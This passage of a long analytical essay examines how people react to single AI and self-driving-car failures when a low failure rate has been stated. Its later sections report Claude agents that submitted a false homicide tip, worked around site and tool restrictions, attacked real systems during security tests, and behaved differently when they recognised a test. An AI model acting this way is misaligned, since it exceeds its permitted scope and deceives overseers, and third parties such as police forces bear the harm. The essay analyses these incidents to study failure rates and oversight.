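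Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They bid 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy errors lowered people's general expectations of AI more than hard ones did. They also clearly lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when there were five errors. Projection may therefore be fading as people get used to AI that does one task very well and another very badly. Or it may be easier to avoid when people see all ten attempts and can work out where the tool fails, which the parents in the Dewey experiment couldn't do.

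The bids also suggest that people respond too little to differences in an AI's error rate. Someone who cared only about average winnings should have bid 45 cents if they expected the tool to keep succeeding 90% of the time, and 25 cents if they expected 50%. The actual bids were only 6 cents apart, and participants were far too pessimistic about the better tool. However, they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves more than the AI. Every participant also saw at least one failure, so Anthis and colleagues can't show whether the first error caused most of the pessimism.

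### When people blame AI less

In several experiments, people reacted less harshly to AI than to humans. In a study of 250 participants, *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that human errors caused stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether minor or severe. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm.

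Experiments using stories about car crashes disagree on whether people judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about accidents involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. They blamed the self-driving car more, especially if the victim died. But in 2020 studies by Awad and colleagues and by Gill, people found it more acceptable for an automated vehicle to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so. All the crashes were imagined, and small differences between the stories may have affected whom people blamed.

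In Stuart and Kneer's study, 513 participants read about a risky decision by a person, a corporation or an AI, and blamed the AI least when the decision led to harm. Stuart and Kneer argue that people are lenient toward the AI because a bad outcome makes them look for someone who can be held responsible, such as the AI's creator (the developer, in the hospital story).

Blame and generalization can therefore move in opposite directions. Nobody blames a faulty brake the way they blame a drunk driver, but they won't get into the car either. The averages in Manoli and colleagues' second study show the same split. Participants judged the AI that sabotaged its office a little less harshly than the human who did, yet only the AI damaged the reputation of its whole group. (In the first study, the text says that wrongdoing counted more against the chatbot than against the human, but the averages show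 the reverse.)

People's answers to a survey question about who was at fault are therefore weak evidence of whether they think the model is safe. A reader may be less angry at the assistant than at a doctor who gave the same advice, and still expect the assistant to give that advice again.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments stated a low failure rate and then showed participants one incident. A brief search found no experiment that did, though one may exist. Anthis and colleagues came fairly close, but their lowest error rate was 10%, or 100,000 times the rate in the hospital story. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment whose participants learned that an AI was 85% accurate and might miss images that look easy. The researchers included this notice to keep people from losing trust after an isolated error, but they didn't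 test whether it worked.

A direct test would need at least four groups. Everyone would read about an assistant that has 50 million conversations a week. Half would also read the developer's stated rate of one serious failure per million conversations. Within each half, some would read the hospital story and others a neutral story about the same assistant.

Afterwards, participants who had seen the rate would say whether they thought it was right. Everyone would estimate how many serious failures to expect in the next million conversations, and say whether the assistant and those of other companies are safe enough for a health question. They could also choose between the assistant and a search engine to answer a question for a cash prize, since people don't always do what they say in surveys. In a separate session some weeks earlier, they would have judged a 70% forecast of rain after a dry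 day, to identify those who tend to judge a probability by one result.

The most important comparison is between how far the hospital story lowers the safety rating with a stated rate and how far it does so without one. If the outcome orientation leads people to call the model unsafe, the fall should be larger when they have seen the rate, because the rate will have seemed like a promise that the model would not fail. The fall should also be largest among those who called the rain forecast wrong. If the fall is just as large without the rate, the outcome orientation explains why people reject the number but not why they reject the model. A smaller fall with the rate would mean that the rate had reassured people, as the expert's 5% figure did in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story.

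A few variations would help separate the other explanations. The bad advice could be an absurd mistake or an understandable one, the adviser could be a doctor, and the assistant could be in a pilot of 10,000 conversations.

| If people are showing | The incident should |
|---|---|
| Outcome orientation | Make them call the stated rate wrong, even if they expect no more failures than before |
| Hindsight bias | Raise their estimate of how likely the failure was beforehand |
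| Human projection | Do more damage when few people would have made the same mistake |
| Algorithmic transference | Lower their opinion of other assistants more than a doctor's mistake lowers their opinion of other doctors |
| Sound weighing of the evidence | Raise their estimate of the failure rate a lot after the pilot and hardly at all after 50 million conversations |

More than one of these could be true of the same person. Whatever the reason, a participant who reacts as strongly to an incident in a week of mass use as to one in the pilot is ignoring how much the system was used.

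The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that seeing the rate changes the effect of the hospital story by 0.35 standard deviations, about the size of the differences in Longoni and colleagues' first three studies. An experiment with four equal groups would need about 1,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the change were half that size, the experiment would need about 4,100 participants, more than Longoni and colleagues recruited for all 13 of their studies.

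## Self-driving cars: single crashes beside published crash rates

The record of self-driving cars is the closest thing to that experiment outside a laboratory. Some developers publish crash rates, and a bad crash becomes national news, so people sometimes hear about a single failure and a stated rate together. Uber seems to have published no crash rate before one of its cars killed a woman in 2018. Cruise announced one five days before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in 2023. Waymo was already publishing regular updates to its crash rate when one of its cars hit a child in 2026.

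### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The Arizona broadcaster AZPM called Herzberg's death the first involving an autonomous test vehicle.

Nobody could compare the death with a stated rate. Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate companies, later learned that Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driven by its software in the 18 months before the death. Most were minor rear-end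 collisions, but in one the car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane.

As a rough comparison, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. If Uber's cars had driven 5 million miles by the time of the crash (a guess, since the figure depends on the company's own logs), a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of a fatal crash. Like an incident in a small pilot, the death was therefore real evidence that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

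The investigation found that Uber's software couldn't determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. The software recognized a bicycle moving in front of the car only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Police had already determined that the operator was watching a television show during the drive.

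The NTSB blamed the distracted operator for the crash and also criticized Uber. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB asked federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before allowing them on public roads. It also wanted states to make companies plan for inattentive operators.

KQED reported that Uber stopped testing in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, then left Arizona altogether, eliminating about 300 jobs. This doesn't look like an overreaction to one death, because every car with that software would have had the same trouble with people who cross in the middle of a block. People cross that way often enough that an ordinary test program should have covered it.

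Other companies also slowed their testing, according to AZPM. This could be algorithmic transference, since their cars ran different software. But many of them also relied on a person to stay alert while watching a car that seldom needed help, and the crash was a good reason to worry about that.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On September 27, 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, estimated that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise published the estimates in a press release on PR Newswire, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

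Five days later, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Even a collision this bad was compatible with Cruise's announcement. In Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, human drivers had 11.76 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, so the 74% reduction Cruise announced would leave about three per million. GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024) reports that the fleet had driven up to 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023. At Cruise's stated rate, about 15 such collisions would be expected over 5 million miles.

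There were better reasons to question Cruise's announcement. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that self-driving cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as Uber drivers in San Francisco, and less often than the drivers in either of the two studies behind Cruise's benchmark. Uber drivers would therefore have been a tougher comparison. The benchmark rates may be higher partly because those studies recorded minor bumps that ordinary drivers never report. Cruise had also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, but to get that figure it simply assumed that human ride-hail drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

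The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers Cruise's public service, lists two grounds. The first is that the cars weren't safe. The DMV reasoned from the attempt to pull over that the cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" to incidents involving a pedestrian. The second is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. At a meeting the day after the crash, DMV officials saw video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise told them that it had moved again. They learned this from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

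The DMV did not mention any crash rate in the order, including Cruise's own figures. It drew a conclusion about the whole fleet from one car's behavior. In a second order, covering cars that Cruise was testing without a driver, the California DMV (2023) acknowledged that none of those cars had been in the crash but worried that they would behave the same way. It let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers.

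The crash alone doesn't seem to have prompted the DMV to act. The DMV knew from October 3 that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, and it let the fleet keep driving. It acted only after it learned that the car had also dragged the pedestrian and that Cruise hadn't mentioned this. Officials learned both facts together, so we can't tell from the dates whether either would have been enough alone.

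Accounts differ on how dishonest Cruise was. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. In the summary Cruise published, the firm concluded that staff had meant to inform officials by showing them the full video, that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal regulators a false record with intent to influence their investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. That charge concerned a written report that left out the dragging, while Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent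 concerned the spoken briefings, so the two don't strictly contradict each other.

The crash rate also came from Cruise, so the omission gave outsiders a sensible reason to doubt that rate even if they understood the probability correctly.

Cruise did not give a failure rate for the defect until two days after the suspension. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. All 950 copies of the software could misclassify a frontal collision with a person low on the ground as a side impact and respond by pulling the car over.

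By Cruise's estimate, a fleet that had driven 5 million miles had between a 5% and a 39% chance of such a collision, so this one came early, but not implausibly early. The added risk from the defect also looks small compared with the risk of ordinary driving. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, and the defect would add 0.01 to 0.1. The comparison is loose, because a risk of serious injury isn't the same as a serious injury, and Cruise had an interest in a low estimate. Insurance Journal (2023) printed the estimate in its story about the recall, so at least some readers saw a rate alongside the crash.

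Other people had objected to Cruise well before October. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the city had already asked the state to set safety requirements before letting driverless services expand. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was also looking at more than one crash. It said its investigation began with two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

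The suspension seems justified to me only on the narrower of two readings, so it is worth keeping them apart.

If a regulator has just seen a dangerous fault in every car and can't rely on the company to describe its own accidents, it has good grounds to stop the cars until both problems are fixed. But one crash wasn't enough to conclude that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

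### Waymo's crash rates and their critics

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has published far more than Uber or Cruise did. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in a peer-reviewed paper. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported these rates:

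| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, judging by Waymo's percentages. Human drivers would have had about 58. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over the same distance.

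Some critics object to the choice of human drivers used for comparison. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the "average driver" in the industry's safety claims includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. The age of the cars seems to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

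Excluding drunk drivers from the human crash rate is harder, because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. But to match Waymo, sober drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average, and sobriety alone probably doesn't make that much difference.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for time of day, and Waymo combines the records of many software versions. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but none seems large enough to turn the reductions into increases.

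IIHS published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. The institute's researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

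IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and no other company volunteered its mileage. When another company's car hits someone, journalists can't look up the mileage they would need to calculate that company's crash rate.

### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a line of traffic and run into the road between two vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the Waymo's speed before braking at 17 mph, in a 25-mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

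CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) had the latest figures then available, which ran to September 2025. Through June 2026, Waymo counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one every 39 million miles. Waymo reported driving 4 million miles a week in 2026, so at that rate it would have about five such crashes a year. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had more than one a week. A crash of this kind was bound to happen sooner or later at either rate, so this one was almost no evidence against Waymo's rate.

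NHTSA opened an investigation within five days, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions no crash rate. The agency wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard around, and whether it had kept to the speed limits. A rate averaged over 127 million miles can't show that, because hardly any of those miles were driven outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. The question about speed was also fair, because the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in under two seconds.

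Waymo responded that its car had slowed to 6 mph before contact and that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, TechSpot reported. If the model is right, the software reacted better than a person would have. But the model doesn't show whether a careful parent would have been driving past that line of cars at 17 mph.

Press coverage of the crash included readings both against Waymo and in its favor. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) presented the investigation as the second recent one into how Waymo's cars behave near children. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that labor leaders and other critics called for a suspension. In March, the same outlet's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant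 Elementary* (2026) reported that federal investigators had concluded the car did not behave recklessly. The NTSB's public summary contains no such conclusion and describes every aspect of the crash as still under investigation, so the March article read more into the incident in Waymo's favor than the summary supports.

Opening an investigation was a modest step that left the cars on the road. Suspending them because of the Santa Monica crash alone would have been much harder to defend. NHTSA had closed an earlier investigation in July 2025 without further action, after 22 reports that included 17 collisions. The agency cited two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

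The other investigation involving children concerned Waymo cars that repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. It had stronger evidence, although it attracted no story as vivid as a child hit by a car. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 and that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while its buses were running. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, after it had already installed a fix.

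In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents would not show up in its injury rate, and the cars can have a very good crash record while sharing a fault that will eventually hurt a child.

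### Public fear before and after the crashes

AAA, the American motoring club, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Drivers who said they would be afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

Fear of self-driving cars had been falling before Herzberg's death and rose afterwards. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) linked the rise to several recent incidents, including the Tempe crash. That is plausible, but fear was already at 78% in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017), a year before anyone had died this way. It then fell by 15 points in less than a year for reasons the surveys don't explain, so an unexplained rise of similar size wouldn't be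 surprising.

The Cruise crash had even less effect on public attitudes. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reports that fear had stayed level since rising sharply in 2023. AAA usually publishes this survey in March, so the rise probably came months before the October crash. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% of drivers in the 2025 survey would trust a self-driving car, up from 9%.

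Batur and Pendyala reported that only about one in fourteen of 8,567 American adults surveyed in early 2026 had ridden in a driverless car. In Insurance Journal (2019), Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, guessed that fear of self-driving cars had lasted because of the attention incidents receive, or simply because people fear the unknown.

### What people were reacting to

Nothing in this record shows that anyone called a car unsafe because they thought a crash disproved a published rate. AAA asked about fear, and a driver could believe every number on Waymo's website and still be afraid of a car with an empty front seat. The surveys also didn't ask people what they thought the crash rate was, so their results don't distinguish people who misread a rate from people who had never heard of one.

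The DMV had to justify its suspension under regulations on unsafe vehicles and misleading information, so its order doesn't show what the staff thought of Cruise's 65%. Critics may also have had reasons they didn't give. Labor leaders represent people whose jobs driverless cars could replace, and San Francisco was already fighting the expansion before it could use the Cruise crash as an argument.

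Comparing the three companies doesn't isolate the effect of a published rate either. Uber's crash halted its testing even though there was no stated rate to contradict, which shows that people can judge a system unsafe without one. But Herzberg died, Cruise withheld information, and the girl in Santa Monica wasn't seriously hurt, and any of those differences could outweigh the effect of a published rate. These crashes are also famous because people reacted to them. Waymo's own figures imply about 180 injury crashes by June 2026, of which most readers could probably name only one or two.

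## Chatbots and AI agents: incidents reported without a count of uses

Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone who hears about a crash can work out how surprising it was. Readers can rarely do this for a chatbot or an AI agent. The company knows how many conversations or tasks its system handled, but seldom publishes that number alongside an incident and often hasn't published a failure rate either. An outcome-oriented reader then has no stated rate to reject, but may still decide that the system is unsafe.

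### What the incident databases count

Two public databases track AI failures. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, the AI Incident Database, as a collective memory of the harms and near-harms that AI systems have caused in real use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The other, the OECD's incident monitor, is more automated. Its software searches news coverage for events that fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or a hazard, and AI drafts a summary of each.

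One entry in the monitor, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers security tests in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. The summary mentions the three organizations but not the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had checked to find them, although Defense One (2026) had reported that number in July. The entry combines three break-ins and is dated September 1, but the events took place between April and July. A monthly plot of the monitor's entries would therefore reflect news coverage as much as AI behavior.

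The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose that in one year the use of AI doubles, the failure rate halves, and journalists become 50% more likely to report a failure. The database will then gain 50% more incidents than it did the year before, even though each use is half as likely to fail.

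Real counts are open to the same doubt. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 56%. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 300 million in December 2024. If all AI use had also tripled and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half. But nobody knows how much total use grew, and reporters were paying far more attention to AI by 2024. The database also includes scams and faked videos in which the AI did exactly what its user wanted, so a failure rate makes little sense for those cases.

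Incident databases are much better for learning what kinds of failure occur than how often they occur. Gao and colleagues used 874 incidents this way, comparing them with the worries of software developers who build products on other companies' models. A developer who has never thought about a certain kind of failure can learn from a single report that it happens.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

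On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as if it might know something about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story.

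The tip misled nobody, so under the OECD's definition it was at most a hazard, not an incident. The AI Incident Database could still include it as a near-harm.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. It groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds: running commands through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting past a restriction on data, and evading a limit on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier.

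Anthropic calls these cases examples, without saying how many it found or how many tasks it reviewed. The Associated Press gave neither number. One false tip would be alarming if Claude had visited 500 web pages during that exercise, but if it had visited 50 million, readers could infer little from the tip about how often such things happen. Even the number of pages would be too broad a denominator, since very few pages have a form through which a false tip could reach a detective. The best denominator would be the number of times Claude came across a sensitive form and had to decide whether to submit it.

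Headline writers had no failure rate to report, so they described the behavior, and some made it sound much more alarming than others did.

| Outlet | How the headline put it |
|---|---|
| Fox 29, a Philadelphia station | The tip "went to spam folder" |
| IANS, an Indian news agency | Claude "took unintended actions" |
| Reuters, in The Jakarta Post | "New rogue AI incidents" |
| Engadget | Agents "tried to break into government websites" |
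| Futurism | "Police Furious" |

Wilson (2026) put the lack of consequences in the headline, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. Landymore (2026) led with the reaction in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Moon's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits the misuse of a software flaw better than the false tip. The word "rogue" in The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) suggests an AI with aims of its own. But Anthropic said that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

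None of these headlines accused Anthropic of misstating a failure rate. Some readers may have assumed that the rate was zero, much as many participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of solving a problem. The tip would still have violated those readers' expectations, even though Anthropic never promised zero failures. Human projection is at least as likely to explain the reaction. Most people who had to try out random web pages would have stopped at a form about a murder, so Claude's failure to stop looks like a lack of basic judgment.

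### What the police objected to

The police department's statement said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators looking for answers, and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from submitting false information. The police were notified 81 days after the tip, and The Business Times quoted them as calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

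Neither complaint depends on how often Claude does this. The police ran a website that someone else's test reached. They weren't customers weighing a small risk against a useful product. For an outsider like this, the total number of failures matters more than the failure rate per task. If AI agents carried out a billion tasks a week, even an excellent failure rate of one false tip per 10 million tasks would mean police forces received 100 false tips a week.

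The delay is a separate matter from the model's behavior. As with Cruise's omission of the dragging, people who learn that a company was slow to report one failure have reason to wonder about others, whatever they think of probabilities. But Cruise's officials already knew what their car had done, while Anthropic found its cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The public dates don't show how much of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so it's unclear how far the delay reflects a monitoring problem or, if the company noticed and waited, a problem with honesty.

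Anthropic said it was modifying Claude's training to make such behavior less likely, and it cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), explained that access would stay off until the company was confident it could monitor its agents. The Ukrainian headline is a judgment about the company in general, but the evidence for it includes Anthropic's decision to disconnect its tests as well as one strange tip.

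*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), published on a news site for police officers, reported that police officials met with Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic also briefed the White House. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the cases led to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

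### Four incidents and four denominators

Anthropic did publish denominators for the more serious incidents it disclosed in July and September. In those incidents, Claude models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, which involve finding hidden information on a practice network. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access, and they attacked real systems.

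In July the company found three such incidents in 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of runs with internet access that it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

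The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result with one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, in a capture-the-flag challenge with the internet deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

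| Cases searched or tested | Incidents or runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Security tests in the July search | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate in the table is about 25 million times the lowest, though both are correct. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where the model could not reach an outside system, and including them lowers the rate. The first two rows show how hard Anthropic looked, but they are poor estimates of what Claude does when it can reach one.

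Even the July figure probably mixes runs that had a working connection with many that didn't. Readers would most like to know how often Claude attacked a real system when it could reach one, and AISI's runs come closest to an answer. But there were only 43 of them. If they were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and another challenge might give a share outside that range.

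The number of incidents also depends on how they are counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four runs, which Anthropic counts as one incident. Counting each run separately would raise the total from four incidents to at least seven.

A news headline can include a denominator when a company supplies one, as The Next Web's did with the 481 million. A reader who saw only that headline might come away with "four in 481 million", the least informative of the four rates. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gave the number of tests in its text but not in its headline.

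Searching harder for incidents also makes a company's record look worse. Anthropic's tally rose from three to four between July and September because the company searched more transcripts, and the fourth incident happened before the other three. A developer that never looked would have no incidents to disclose, so it would look better in a database that compared companies by their number of incidents. Anyone who follows AI companies only through their disclosures faces the forecaster's dilemma, because they check the record only where something went wrong.

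### Why a test rate isn't a rate in use

Before releasing a model, developers usually publish a system card, which reports how the model did in tests. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one test of coding work, the model did something destructive in 18–25% of cases. But when Anthropic monitored the model's work, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs).

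The two figures measure different kinds of misbehavior. They would be far apart even if they measured the same kind, because the test put the model in a situation that developers had chosen for its difficulty. Testers used "prefill", writing the start of the model's response and letting it continue from there. This can show what a model does once it has started to misbehave, but not how often it starts.

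A rate in use depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of uses in that situation × chance of failure in it)

Tests can estimate how often an agent fails in a given situation, but only data from real use can show how common that situation is. Suppose an agent submits a sensitive form without permission in 10% of the tests that involve one. If one task in 2,000 involves such a form, the agent will make this mistake in one task in 20,000. At an insurance office where half of all tasks involve such a form, it will make the mistake in one task in 20. A journalist who reported that the agent "submits forms without permission 10% of the time" would be wrong in both cases.

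Anthropic and AISI also ran their security tests without the protections that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models. This makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it pushes the failure rate above what the public would see. Anthropic argued in September that the misbehavior in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for attacks of that kind. In October, however, Anthropic reported that milder forms of working around restrictions had turned up in its own internal use as well as in tests.

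A test's failure rate can also be too low, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, left out the full results of one set of tests for this reason. The tests put the model in extreme scenarios where it could, for instance, commit blackmail, and it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic said it did not trust those tests to represent the model's behavior in real situations of that kind. A low failure rate on them would have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

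Monitoring real work avoids some of these problems, but the rates it produces are also easy to misread. If a model got around a restriction in 0.01% of completions and an agent needed 200 completions per task, about 2% of its tasks would include at least one such case, assuming the cases were independent. Monitors also miss cases, as Anthropic's first search did. OpenAI tried to forecast rates in use by simulating deployment and then check the forecasts after release, which is a more direct way to find out how far a test rate can be trusted.

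A company can also lower the failure rate in use without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model would be as inclined to misbehave as before, but fewer attempts would reach a real website.

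### A small share and a large headcount

Reports of the false tip lacked a denominator. In October 2025, OpenAI did give a rate, estimating that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but news headlines reported it as more than a million people a week (about 1.2 million).

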